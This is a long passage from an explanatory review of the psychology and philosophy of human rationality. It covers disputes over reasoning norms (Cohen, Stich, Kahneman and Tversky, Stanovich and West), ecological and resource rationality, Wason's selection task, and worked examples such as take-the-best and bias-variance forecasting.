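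Cohen could say that people know how to test a rule but that strange material stops them from using that knowledge. The result would fit equally well if people knew about stamps and had no general principle for testing rules. Stich also describes subjects who turned over a card they had thought unnecessary and found that it broke the rule. They agreed that the rule was false, but many still insisted that they hadn't needed to see that card, which is hard to explain as a lapse of attention.

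Psychologists have tested whether errors are random slips. Hitchcock (2000) describes a study in which Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave the same people four kinds of reasoning test. People who did badly on one tended to do badly on the others, except for one pair of tests. Mistakes caused only by momentary inattention wouldn't follow this pattern. But lasting limits on memory would produce correlated errors, since people with poor memories presumably struggle with all sentences like the one about Germany, which nearly everyone fails to understand. Cohen sometimes counted such limits as failures of performance, so the results don't refute his position, although it becomes harder to say what evidence could count against it.

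### Whose intuitions count

Stich's main objection is that Cohen assumes everybody has the same competence. French and Korean speakers know different grammars, and it makes no sense to ask which grammar is correct. If people also differ in their principles of reasoning, Cohen's method will justify a different theory for each group. With reasoning, unlike grammar, we do want to know which theory is correct.

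Cohen could say that each person's principles are right for that person, or that the majority's principles are right for everyone. Stich rejects both answers because, under either one, an obvious mistake could count as good reasoning. His example is that most people seem to ignore regression to the mean when they predict things like how the top student in one exam will do in the next. He concludes that most people predict badly, not that regression doesn't matter.

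A defender of Cohen might reply that these people haven't reflected enough, and that if they saw several years of exam results, they would realise their predictions were too extreme. That is plausible, but it weakens Cohen's argument. If reflection includes studying data and learning statistics, people may end up with principles they don't have now, and an experiment can reveal what they lack. Without that study, they may settle on principles that contain fallacies. Edward Stein, in *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994), describes what may be the most sophisticated version of the argument, in which reflective equilibrium determines both the norms and people's actual competence. However, it is difficult to find an amount of reflection that would yield the right norms and also match the competence people actually have.

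Stich prefers to rely on experts. In 1980 he and the psychologist Richard Nisbett proposed that when we criticise an inference, we compare it with the principles that experts accept after reflection. On this view, untrained people's mistakes about probability are no more surprising than their mistakes about physics. The view also allows that people can improve by learning better principles.

The experts' authority has to come from the principles they would defend, because their quick judgements can be wrong too. In one study of the Linda problem, 85 per cent of graduate students in decision science at Stanford's business school made the usual error. But it is fair to ask why the experts' defence of a principle should convince anyone else. If we trust experts because they reason well, we already need some standard of good reasoning to identify them.

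Experts have also changed their theories to fit ordinary judgement. In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. You win $2 if this happens on the first flip, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to your average winnings (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on), and there are infinitely many possibilities, so your average winnings are infinite. Yet no sensible person would pay much to play. Eighteenth-century mathematicians decided that something was wrong with their theory and began to consider what the winnings were worth to the player. Gigerenzer has contrasted this favourably with the modern habit of blaming the human mind. The example shows that ordinary judgement can be evidence against a theory, but not that the theory should always be changed to fit it.

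### Rules that people accept on reflection

Kahneman replied to Cohen by joking that critics like him recognise only two kinds of error, pardonable ones by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists. Kahneman and Tversky's 1982 paper supports a more substantial reply. It distinguishes errors of application, in which people accept a rule but fail to use it, from errors of comprehension, in which they don't understand or accept the rule. A researcher needs no outside authority to criticise an error of application, because the answer conflicts with the subject's own principles.

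Kahneman and Tversky's position is close to Cohen's. They reserved the word "fallacy" for errors that most people would admit to after an explanation, so they too relied on what people accept on reflection. Part of the dispute is about words, since they would call the error in the Linda problem a fallacy and Cohen would call it a failure of performance. But if people apply a rule only when reminded of it, anyone who depends on their judgement has reason to worry.

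If authority comes from acceptance, some rules have more of it than others. In the dice game described earlier, three quarters of students accepted the argument for the conjunction rule once they saw it spelled out. A rule of expected utility theory called independence does much worse. The economist Maurice Allais devised a problem that tests it, of which this is a common version with 100 lottery tickets:

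| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B but D to C. According to the independence rule, you should ignore any tickets that pay the same under both options. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A and B, and also under C and D. Without them, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D, so anyone who prefers A should also prefer C. Allais thought it reasonable to make an exception when one option guarantees a fortune.

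In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed people arguments for and against the independence axiom of expected utility theory. People found Allais's argument against the axiom at least as convincing as the argument for it, and they didn't tend to change their choices to fit it. Acceptance on reflection therefore supports the conjunction rule much better than it supports expected utility theory as a whole.

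The same test applies to Gigerenzer's charge that Kahneman and Tversky appeal to lay intuition when it suits them, as they did in defending probabilities of single events. They could answer that they trust people's considered judgements and distrust their quick ones. This distinction is sensible, but they would have to apply it consistently. Slovic and Tversky gave people both sides of the argument before asking what they thought, which is much stronger evidence of considered judgement than a remark about what most people would say about single events.

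### The standard picture

Most researchers in the field have taken their norms from textbooks without an explicit argument. Samuels and Stich (2004), in *Rationality and Psychology*, use Edward Stein's term "standard picture" for the underlying assumption that being rational means reasoning by principles based on logic, probability theory and decision theory. This picture offers fairly precise standards that are the same for everyone, and it fits the common belief that logic has something to do with how we should think.

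One difficulty is that there are several systems to choose from. Logicians have developed rivals to classical logic, and Cohen himself developed a "Baconian" theory of probability with different rules from the usual ones. The choice matters more for some problems than for others. Even in Cohen's system, a combination of two claims is never more probable than either claim alone, so the system does not justify ranking the feminist bank teller above the bank teller.

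A theorem also doesn't determine what anyone should believe. Suppose you believe that a shop opens every day. It follows that the shop is open today. But if you walk past and find it closed, you should give up your original belief, not conclude that the shop is open. Logic determines which beliefs conflict, but not which one to abandon. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Alvin Goldman used this kind of case to argue that rules of reasoning can't be derived from logic alone.

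Samuels and colleagues consider whether a translation rule could turn statements of logic and probability into rules about what to believe. It might replace "A can't be less probable than A and B" with "you must not believe that A is less probable than A and B". From "if P, then Q" and "P", it could yield the rule that someone who believes both must not believe that Q is false. This second rule avoids the trouble with the shop, because it doesn't require the person to believe Q. But there are endless possible translation rules, and Samuels and colleagues suspect that it will be very hard to justify choosing one of them.

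They may be too pessimistic about the simplest cases. Anyone who believes that A is less probable than A and B believes something false, whatever A and B are. A person who wants true beliefs therefore has a reason to avoid this one, and no elaborate translation is needed. The problem is more serious for decision theory, because a preference can't be false in this way.

If a rule is justified by appeal to truth, people have reason to follow it only because doing so helps them get something they want. The psychologist Jonathan Baron defended decision theory on similar grounds, arguing that it gives people the best chance of satisfying their desires in the long run. Samuels and colleagues reply that people don't have an unlimited future in which to collect the benefits. They also point out that a rule's usefulness depends on a person's abilities and surroundings, an idea that leads to ecological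 and resource rationality.

Stich argues that evolution does not guarantee that people reason well, even if good reasoning is whatever leads to true beliefs. He is responding to the argument that it does, because true beliefs help animals survive, and he finds a version of this argument in the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Rats that fall ill after eating food with an unusual taste will avoid that taste, even if researchers made them ill with radiation as much as 12 hours after the meal. Stich suspects that in the wild, most of their illnesses come from infections that have nothing to do with food. A rat that blames its last unusual meal would then usually be wrong. The habit could still help rats survive, because missing a harmless meal is much less dangerous than eating poison twice.

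A habit can also work well in one setting and fail badly in another. Stich's example is a toad that learns from one bad experience not to eat a nasty species of millipede, but keeps swallowing metal pellets rolled past it until it is too full to jump properly. Evolution therefore doesn't guarantee that people's habits of thought suit the problems they now face, including written questions about probability.

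### Do abler people give the textbook answer?

Stanovich and West tried to settle disputes about norms with data. Slovic and Tversky's experiment gave them the idea that there is evidence for a rule if people who understand a problem better are more likely to accept it. They extended this idea to differences in ability. If more able students tend to give the textbook answer, the others have probably misunderstood something. If more able students tend to reject it, the textbook may be wrong.

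Critics of the heuristics-and-biases programme had used similar reasoning. Cohen pointed out that people's caution in Edwards's poker-chip experiments didn't correlate with measures of intellectual ability, and took this as a sign that the caution wasn't a defect. In 1991 Lopes and Oden complained that nothing supported the idea that people with greater mental capacity would choose as the textbooks prescribe.

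Stanovich and West compared students' answers with their scores on the SAT, the American university admissions test. They ran one study with about 180 students and another with about 530. A positive correlation in the table means that students with higher scores came closer to the textbook answer:

| Task | Correlation with SAT score |
|---|---:|
| Judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is misleadingly believable or unbelievable | 0.41 to 0.47 |
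| Selection task | 0.39 |
| Evaluating arguments without relying on one's own opinion | 0.36 to 0.37 |
| Preferring statistics to a vivid anecdote | 0.35 to 0.38 |
| Judging from a table of data whether two things are related | 0.24 |
| Testing one factor at a time | 0.22 |
| Judging a decision without being swayed by its outcome | 0.17 |

These correlations are modest. Even the combined score for all the tasks in the larger study correlated with SAT scores at 0.55, which accounts for about 30 per cent of the differences between students. But in all of them, students with higher scores tended to give more of the textbook answers. The same was true of the Linda problem, where the 121 students who broke the conjunction rule averaged 82 SAT points lower than the 29 who followed it. In the disease problem about saving 600 people, students who chose consistently across both descriptions also had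 higher scores. These results count against the idea that the usual answers to these problems reflect a more intelligent reading of the question.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Overconfidence has almost no correlation with ability. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the typical correlations for tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning at about 0.20 to 0.35, and Stanovich and colleagues (2013) found that intelligence has very little to do with myside bias, the tendency to favour arguments for one's own opinion. But a missing correlation is poor evidence against a norm, since it would be odd to conclude that myside bias is good reasoning because clever people are just as prone to it.

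Stanovich and West found the reverse pattern on two problems, the cab problem and a version of the disease-test problem about AIDS. Students who based their answers on the witness or the test had higher ability scores than those who gave answers classed as Bayesian. Explaining the textbook answer persuaded few students to adopt it. By Stanovich and West's reasoning, these results suggest that the textbook answer might be wrong.

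That can't be right for the AIDS problem. It used the same figures as the original disease problem, so the textbook answer is again just under 2 per cent, but it also specified that the person was chosen at random and that the test detects every case. No reasonable assumption is left that would raise the answer above 90 per cent, where Stanovich and West found the abler students' answers.

The scoring may explain the reversal. In the AIDS problem, Stanovich and West counted any answer below 10 per cent as Bayesian, so a student who ignored the test result and repeated the base rate of 0.1 per cent would have counted as Bayesian. In the cab problem, they accepted anything from 30 to 70 per cent, which includes a guess of 50. They themselves suspected that many of the students scored as Bayesian in the AIDS problem weren't reasoning that way, since the same students made less use of statistics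 on other problems.

Another experiment required no calculation. Students chose which facts a doctor would need to decide whether a patient with a red rash had an invented disease called Digirosa. About 54 per cent wanted to know how often people without the disease have the rash, and these students had higher SAT scores than the rest. About 42 per cent wanted to know how common the disease is, but their scores were no higher than those of students who didn't ask, even though Bayes's rule requires both facts.

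Another reason to be careful with the positive correlations is that the SAT rewards people who have done well at school, who are also more likely to know the textbook's rules or recognise a test question. Their answers might then show only that they have learned the textbook's rules. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, treat it as an open question whether rationality and intelligence are distinct. If the two kinds of test measure largely the same thing, agreement between them provides little independent support for either.

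### From "is" to "ought"

A more basic objection is that facts about who gives which answer can't show what anyone ought to answer. The philosopher David Hume raised this problem in the eighteenth century, and Elqayam and Evans (2011) apply it to research on reasoning in *Subtracting "ought" from "is"*. They point out that linguists can describe the rules by which some dialects allow "I don't know nothing" without deciding whether people ought to speak that way. They want psychologists to describe reasoning in the same way, without judging it right or wrong.

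Their objection is strongest when several norms compete. In the selection task, choosing A and 3 is a mistake if the aim is to find a card that breaks the rule. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that it can be a sensible way to gather information about whether having a 3 depends on having an A. Stanovich and West found that on a similar problem, students who gave the standard answer had higher SAT scores than those who made the choice Oaksford and Chater defend. This may reveal how abler students understand the task, but it doesn't show that their understanding is the right one.

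Stanovich and West can avoid the formal fallacy by adding a premise, such as "more able people are more likely to be right about disputed problems". Elqayam and Evans accept that an extra premise can repair the argument, but say that it is often hard to justify. The premise may be true as a general tendency, since the AIDS problem is only one exception. If so, the correlations provide some evidence about which norm is correct, just as a good student's answer provides some evidence about the solution to a hard sum, but they can't make a norm correct.

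The same objection threatens Cohen's view, which derives norms from facts about people's intuitions, and Stich's appeal to experts. Buckwalter and Stich (2011) argue that the popularity of reflective equilibrium among philosophers as a way of justifying norms is a challenge to anyone who rejects every step from "is" to "ought". They suggest that Elqayam and Evans may find help in theories on which people have two systems of thinking, usually one quick and automatic and the other slow and deliberate. But if the two systems produce conflicting intuitions about Linda, describing the systems doesn't settle which intuitions should count.

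Other philosophers and psychologists accept part of the objection but want to keep norms. Schurz (2011) agrees that the inference is a fallacy but denies that norms of reasoning rest on intuition or authority. He thinks a norm is justified mainly by leading people to the truth. Fuller and Samuels (2011) think that Elqayam and Evans's arguments challenge, at most, a fairly narrow version of the view that reasoning should meet norms, and doubt that giving norms up would bring the benefits Elqayam and Evans expect. Oaksford and Chater (2011) deny that their research commits the fallacy at all, because it tries to explain how people do reason. But Elqayam and Evans had quoted passages in which Oaksford and Chater described some reasoning as good or bad in an absolute sense. Evans and Elqayam (2020) later studied the psychology of the inference itself in *How and why we reason from is to ought*.

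Schurz's answer works best when there is a truth to reach. Even Elqayam and Evans accept an "ought" that depends on a goal, as when a driver ought to take the second exit to get home. A doctor who wants to know how many patients with a positive test are ill ought to take the base rate into account, regardless of doctors' intuitions or exam results. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C in Allais's problem is harder to criticise in this way. These choices break a rule of decision theory, but it isn't clear which of the person's own goals they frustrate.

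## Rival standards of good judgement

If a rule of reasoning matters only because it helps people reach their goals, one can judge a way of thinking directly by how well it serves those goals. Several accounts of good judgement start from this idea. They disagree about what to evaluate and how much to allow for a person's surroundings and limited time.

Ulrike Hahn argues in the review *Human Rationality* (2026) that even purely descriptive research in this field depends on ideas about how people ought to think. An experimenter who records that someone gave the base rate too little weight, for instance, has decided how much weight it deserved. Researchers who stick to description, as Elqayam and Evans recommend, must therefore still choose a standard of good judgement.

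### Success in a particular environment

In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon began looking for an alternative to economists' description of people, which assumed they knew every option and its consequences and could work out the best one. Real people lack the information and computing power to do this. Chess has a best line of play, for example, but no person or computer can find it because there are too many positions to check. Simon proposed that people satisfice, which means they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. Someone looking for a flat might take the first one below a certain rent and within half an hour of work.

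Simon first thought of satisficing, or choosing an option that is good enough, as a second-best method for people who "have not the wits to maximize". But he also compared a mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, and said that researchers have to study them together. Gigerenzer took up that idea in the 1990s and named it ecological rationality. On this view, a way of judging is good if it succeeds in the environment where people use it. Researchers usually evaluate a procedure by measuring how often its predictions are correct.

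Gigerenzer thinks people need this standard outside Savage's small worlds. A company launching a new product can't list everything that might happen, so it can't weigh every possible outcome by its probability.

Take-the-best is a heuristic for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It uses yes-or-no cues. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs where it gives an answer at all. Suppose someone knows the following about two cities:

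| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---:|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | no | no |
| Top-league football team | 90% | yes | no |
| Trade fair | 70% | no | yes |
| University | 60% | no | yes |

1. Start with the most valid cue. Neither city is the capital, so move on to the next cue.
2. Stop at the first cue that separates the cities. Only A has a football team.
3. Choose the city that has the feature, which is A.

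The person never considers the trade fair or the university. Someone who counted the cues in favour of each city, a method known as tallying, would choose B by two to one.

Bayes's rule supports A, provided that the cues are independent once one knows which city is larger. The football team favours A by 9 to 1. The trade fair and the university favour B by 7 to 3 and 3 to 2, or 3.5 to 1 combined. The overall odds are therefore 9 to 3.5 in favour of A, a probability of 72 per cent. But if the three validities were 75, 70 and 70 per cent, the team would favour A by only 3 to 1 and the other two cues would together favour B by about 5.4 to 1, so take-the-best would still choose A but would probably be wrong.

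*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) cites a general proof that take-the-best is optimal when the cues are independent in this way and the odds from each cue exceed the combined odds from all the cues after it. So in some environments people can ignore most of what they know without losing accuracy.

The more surprising claim is that simple rules can predict better than methods that use more information. Gigerenzer and two colleagues compared several methods on 20 prediction problems, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to one part of the data and tested its predictions on the rest. Multiple regression, the standard statistical technique for weighting cues, fitted the first part very well. On the new data, it was less accurate than tallying, and take-the-best was more accurate than both. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues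 on average, compared with 7.7 for the others. When the researchers asked audiences to guess the result in advance, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

When Brighton tested take-the-best and machine-learning methods only on new cases, take-the-best was better at judging city sizes at every sample size. An earlier study had seemed to show that the machine-learning methods overtake it once they have enough data, but its final test included the cases the methods had learned from, which favours methods that fit known data closely.

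### How a biased rule can predict better

Statisticians explain such results by splitting the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction over many samples of data. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is variation that no method can predict.

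Suppose a town's temperature in May averages 15 degrees, and single days vary independently around that average with a variance of 16 (a standard deviation of 4 degrees). Clara and Omar each forecast the temperature for one day next May. Clara averages the four past readings she has. Her method has no bias, but the average of four readings has a variance of 16 ÷ 4, or 4. Omar ignores the readings and always forecasts 14 degrees, the national average. His forecast has a bias of 1 degree and no variance.

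- Clara: 0 + 4 + 16 = 20
- Omar: 1 + 0 + 16 = 17

Omar's forecasts are better, although he ignores everything known about the town. Clara would match him with 16 readings and do better with 25, which would reduce her variance to 0.64 and her total to 16.64.

Someone who used both the town's readings and the national average could do better than either Clara or Omar. With four readings, giving the readings a fifth of the weight and the average four fifths produces a total of 16.8. Clara trusts four readings too much, and Omar benefits from avoiding that mistake. But choosing the right weights requires some idea of how much towns differ from the national average. Equal weights would produce a total of 17.25, slightly worse than ignoring the readings.

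Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the success of take-the-best in a similar way. Cues often overlap, since a city with a trade fair probably also has good transport. Take-the-best ignores these connections, while more complex methods try to estimate them and, with little data, often get them wrong. They tested this explanation by comparing take-the-best with a version that allows for the connections. Take-the-best did better in one artificial environment and worse in another. It had no bias in either, and nearly all the difference came from variance. We therefore can't judge how well a method will predict from its simplicity alone.

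The formula also applies less directly to the city problem than to temperatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that the error splits this way when it is measured by squared distance. When an answer is either right or wrong, as in the city problem, bias and variance combine differently. Other versions of the formula cover that case, but in them variance isn't always harmful.

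More importantly, "bias" in the formula means something different from "bias" in the heuristics-and-biases programme. Omar's forecasts are biased because they are a degree too low on average, but he breaks no rule of probability. Bayesian statisticians introduce this kind of bias on purpose when they start from what they know about similar cases. Someone who ranks "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller" does break a rule of probability, and no reduction in variance makes that ranking correct.

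### Who picks the environment?

A heuristic can succeed in one environment and fail in another, so the verdict on it depends on which environment the researcher chooses. The 20 prediction problems weren't a random sample of the problems people meet in life, and ten of them came from a textbook on regression. Brunswik's complaint about unrepresentative questions therefore applies to them too, although they weren't chosen to make one particular method fail.

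Which method is best also depends on which measure of success a person cares about. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out the best way to divide money among investments, but he divided his own retirement savings equally. Researchers later tested equal division against 14 more complex methods on seven investment problems, giving those methods ten years of data to learn from. Of the 15 methods, equal division came first on one measure of return adjusted for risk, fifth on another, and second for avoiding frequent trading.

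New environments are harder still, because people have to choose a method before they know whether it will work. A baseball player can catch a ball that is already high in the air by running so that the angle of gaze stays constant. This doesn't work at the start of the ball's flight, when the player has to watch how fast the ball seems to rise instead. Practice teaches players which method to use, but someone facing an unfamiliar kind of decision may have had no practice. Gigerenzer and Brighton admit that researchers are far from fully understanding how people select a heuristic. More recently, the introduction to the special issue *Adaptive Biases in the Wild* also left it to future research to determine the limits within which biases are useful.

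The heuristics that have done well in these tests also differ from those in the original experiments. Take-the-best, unlike representativeness, is precise enough to run on a computer. Gigerenzer and Brighton complain that psychologists have used representativeness to explain both the gambler's fallacy and belief in the hot hand, which are opposite expectations. The criticism is fair, but it also means that the success of take-the-best is not evidence that representativeness works well.

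### Adding the cost of thinking

Savage noticed that his theory could require an absurd amount of thought. Someone required to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking, but suspected that this would lead to paradox.

Resource rationality is an attempt to make that allowance. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat human thought as the best use of limited computing resources. They also evaluate procedures, but they subtract the time and effort each one takes. Out of all the procedures h that a person's brain can carry out, the best is the one with the highest value of

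E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of running h],

where E means the average over the situations the person is likely to face. A slow procedure that gives slightly better answers can therefore be worse than a quick one.

Lieder and Griffiths have applied this idea to anchoring. In the best-known experiment, from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article, a wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65. People judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

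*Pause before action* describes a model by Lieder and his colleagues in which a person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers small changes to the estimate. The more plausible the new estimate is compared with the current one, the more likely the person is to adopt it. The estimate gradually moves towards plausible values, so someone who stops early ends up too close to the anchor.

A simplified version, without the random element, shows why stopping early can be sensible. Suppose the anchor is 40 points too low and each adjustment halves the remaining error. Each point of error carries a penalty of 1, and each adjustment carries a penalty of 4.

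| Adjustments | Remaining error | Total cost |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 24 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 5 | 17 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 18.5 |

The best choice is to stop after three adjustments, with an estimate 5 points too low. Someone whose anchor was 40 points too high should stop 5 points too high. Their different anchors leave their estimates 10 points apart, yet neither person could have done better under these conditions. If errors mattered twice as much, a fourth adjustment would be worthwhile and the difference would shrink to 5 points.

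In two experiments published in 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues varied how much people lost by being slow and by being wrong. People adjusted their estimates less when the penalty for slowness was higher, and more when the penalty for errors was higher. This happened both with anchors the researchers provided and with people's own starting guesses.

The wheel of fortune is harder to explain. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect in that experiment. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies of the standard task that found no evidence that people adjust from the anchor. If adjusting takes effort, tired people should adjust less. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites one experiment in which mentally depleted people did adjust less, but itself found that grogginess after waking at night did not increase anchoring. The model also doesn't explain why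 anyone would start from a number on a wheel, since a person making good use of limited time would presumably start from their own guess.

A more general objection is that a researcher can excuse almost any error by choosing the costs afterwards. In the table, stopping 5 points short is the best choice for any cost between 2.5 and 5 per adjustment. A researcher who sees only the final estimate can pick a cost in that range and declare the person who made the estimate rational. To avoid this, researchers have to measure or vary the costs separately, as in the 2018 experiments, or use the same assumption to predict behaviour in different tasks.

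*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (2025) describes a model that takes the second approach. In it, people update their beliefs by drawing a limited number of samples. The model predicts that drawing too few leads to different errors in different tasks. People anchor when the experimenter sets the starting point, and they tend to repeat their previous belief when they start from it.

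Even good predictions of this kind would show only that people respond sensibly to the time and effort that thinking takes, not that they strike the best possible balance. Lieder and Griffiths don't expect people's heuristics to be perfect by this standard, and because people can fall short of it, it is more useful than a standard they meet by definition. Lieder's research page on resource rationality presents it as a realistic standard for assessing people and an achievable target for improving them.

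Savage's worry about paradox remains, because finding the best procedure also takes thought, and so does deciding how much thought to give to finding it. Defenders can answer that people don't need to work this out if evolution and learning have already given them good procedures, but the strength of that answer depends on how good those procedures are.

### Rational analysis and Wason's cards

Rational analysis assumes that people's mental abilities are very well adapted to their environment. The researcher specifies what goal an ability serves, what environment it has adapted to and what limits it works under, then derives the best solution and compares it with what people do. The psychologist John Anderson developed the method around 1990 and applied it to memory. People can't keep everything equally easy to recall, so a good memory gives priority to whatever they are most likely to need.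 Forgetting the rest is then an advantage. If Anderson is right, there is a good reason why frequent things tend to come to mind easily, which is what the availability heuristic relies on.

Oaksford and Chater applied the method to Wason's selection task, in which many people turn over the cards with A and 3 instead of A and 7. In *Bayesian Rationality* (2007), they argue that these choices make more sense as reasoning about probabilities than as failed logic.

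An everyday claim of the same form is that everyone who eats a certain mushroom gets a rash. You can question someone who ate the mushroom, someone who didn't, someone with a rash or someone without one. Suppose 10 per cent of people ate the mushroom, 20 per cent have a rash, and you think it equally likely that the claim is true and that the mushroom has nothing to do with rashes.

The person with a rash is worth questioning. If the claim is true, half of the people with rashes ate the mushroom, but if there is no connection, only a tenth did. A "yes" raises the probability of the claim from 50 to 83 per cent, and a "no" lowers it to 36. The person without a rash could refute the claim by saying "yes", but the chance of that is only 5 per cent. A "no" is far more likely and raises the probability only to 53 per cent.

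Oaksford and Chater measured the value of each choice by how much it reduces uncertainty on average. A question that is certain to settle an even chance is worth 1 bit. The table gives these values for the mushroom example, and for a case where both features are common:

| Person | Matching card | 10% ate it, 20% have a rash | 60% ate it, 80% have a rash |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ate the mushroom | A | 0.61 | 0.11 |
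| Has a rash | 3 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Has no rash | 7 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Didn't eat it | G | 0.01 | 0.07 |

When the features are rare, the order of the values matches how often people choose the corresponding cards: A most often, then 3, 7 and G. When the features are common, the 7 card becomes the most useful. Oaksford and Chater argue that people usually assume rarity because most categories we talk about include only a small share of things. Few things are ravens, for example, and most things are not black.

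This explanation is elegant, but the instructions count against it. Wason's rule concerned only the four cards, not a large population they came from, so turning over the 3 can't help to test it. People who choose the 3 may be using a good strategy for everyday claims, but it doesn't work on this question. Their answer itself can be defended only by assuming that they took the cards as a sample.

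The evidence that people respond to rarity is also mixed. The summary of *Bayesian Rationality* mentions several new predictions that experiments have confirmed. But in a set of experiments in 1999, Klaus Oberauer and two colleagues varied how common the features were, and people's choices followed the predictions weakly or not at all.

In rational analysis, researchers can revise the goal or the description of the environment when people's behaviour doesn't match the supposedly best solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This is a normal way to improve a scientific explanation, but a researcher who keeps revising the problem until the behaviour counts as optimal can't cite the result as evidence that people reason well.

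The method has worked best for perception and movement, where people often come close to the mathematical ideal. An entry on rationality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses this as evidence against theories that attribute errors to the fast, automatic system of thinking. Vision and movement are fast and need no deliberation, yet rational models describe them well. People also practise these abilities all day with immediate feedback, which few people get for judgements about conditional rules.

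### Intelligence and inquiry

In *The Rationality of Intelligence* (1991), a chapter in a book on Cohen's philosophy, Lopes and Gregg Oden argued that researchers should judge people's thinking by how intelligent it is, not by how closely it follows formal rules. An intelligent person has to cope with poorly defined problems, using incomplete and sometimes mistaken information. A method that gives perfect answers only when every figure is available and correct may be less useful than one that gives decent answers across many kinds of problem.

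This standard covers more of everyday thinking than a test of one heuristic on one kind of prediction, and it is harder to apply. Researchers can count correct predictions or calculate the best time to stop adjusting, but they have no agreed way to weigh a method's usefulness across many problems against its accuracy on one. Lopes and Oden give good reasons to want more from a mind than formal correctness, although they provide no measure that would settle a dispute about a particular answer.

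Hahn's entry on human rationality (2026) in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that existing norms are incomplete, since they don't cover many questions that seem to have better and worse answers, such as when to stop looking for evidence. In *Bounded Rationality*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that mid-twentieth-century decision theorists left out factors that rational people should respond to, and that psychologists who relied on their theory then mistook sensible responses for irrational ones.

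In *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024), Thorstad develops a theory of rational inquiry for people with limited abilities. He separates how well someone conducts an inquiry from how well the evidence supports the resulting belief, which the other accounts tend to treat as one. Inquiry includes deciding which questions to pursue, how to pursue them and when to stop. Thorstad judges these decisions by their consequences, including the time they take and the accuracy of the beliefs they produce. In the anchoring example, someone who stops after three adjustments may have inquired well and still have a belief that is 5 points off.

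Thorstad also argues that people with limited abilities sometimes have to give up coherence to gain accuracy. Someone who uses a different shortcut for each kind of question may be more accurate than someone who uses one method for everything, but the shortcuts will sometimes give conflicting answers.

Philosophers disagree about whether the standard of good judgement should take human limits into account. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes one response, that these limits are irrelevant to how people ought to think. Arithmetic makes this plausible. Someone with two seconds to multiply 47 by 38 might sensibly answer "about 1,800", but the product is still 1,786. A defender of the textbook rules can say that limits excuse a wrong answer but don't make it right. Thorstad can largely accept this, because he is mainly judging the decision to stop at a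 rough answer.

His view faces a harder problem because the consequences of an inquiry include things unrelated to the truth. If someone offers you $1,000 not to read a medical report, you may have a good reason to leave it unread, but it would be odd to count this as good judgement about your health. The best reply is again to judge the inquiry and the belief separately. You might do well to take the money, but you still shouldn't be confident that you are healthy.

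### One wrong answer, several verdicts

Someone who says that R is more common as the first letter of a word than as the third is wrong about English, whichever of these accounts is right. The answer is still coherent if it doesn't conflict with the person's other beliefs. The accounts differ over whether the person has judged badly.

By the ecological standard, whether always answering "first" is a good method depends on which questions make up the environment. "First" is correct for most consonants but for none of those in the 1973 experiment, and hardly anyone needs to answer such questions outside a laboratory. It also depends on what other methods people could have used. If English speakers can keep track of individual letters as well as the German students did, always answering "first" is a poor method even across all consonants.

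Under resource rationality, whether a quick judgement is good enough depends on the stakes. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1, a quick impression is right 60 per cent of the time, and counting the Rs on a page always gives the right answer. Counting adds 40 cents to the average winnings, so it is worth doing only if the person would accept less than 40 cents for the effort. A quick answer is therefore fine when filling in a questionnaire but careless when designing a word game.

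A rational analysis would start with the purpose of memory for words. People hear and say words from the beginning, so it makes sense that they find words more easily by their first sound than by their third letter. Their memory may be close to ideal for speech and still mislead them about spelling. A researcher who assumed its purpose was to estimate letter frequencies would judge it much more harshly.

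Lopes and Oden would want to know how the person reached the answer. Someone who relied on the general pattern for consonants had better grounds for it than someone who only noticed that "road" came to mind before "car".

*Rationality wars* argues for a pluralist view of rationality, which accepts different aims and standards. The letter question makes this view attractive because several of the verdicts answer different questions and can all be true. Pluralism is less helpful when a person has to decide what to believe next. On Thorstad's account, the subjects may have been right to spend only a few seconds on R, but such brief thought gave them little reason to be confident in the answer.

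## From laboratory finding to general verdict

In 1987 Newsweek ran an article about researchers at a business school in the American Midwest who hoped to help executives make better decisions. It called most people "woefully muddled information processors", referred to ordinary decision-makers as "saps" and "suckers", and joked that a full list of their flaws would "demoralize" Solomon. Lopes began *The Rhetoric of Irrationality* with this article. She doubted that anyone could measure in a laboratory whether people choose and plan wisely in everyday life, and she wanted to trace how laboratory studies had led to such a broad message.

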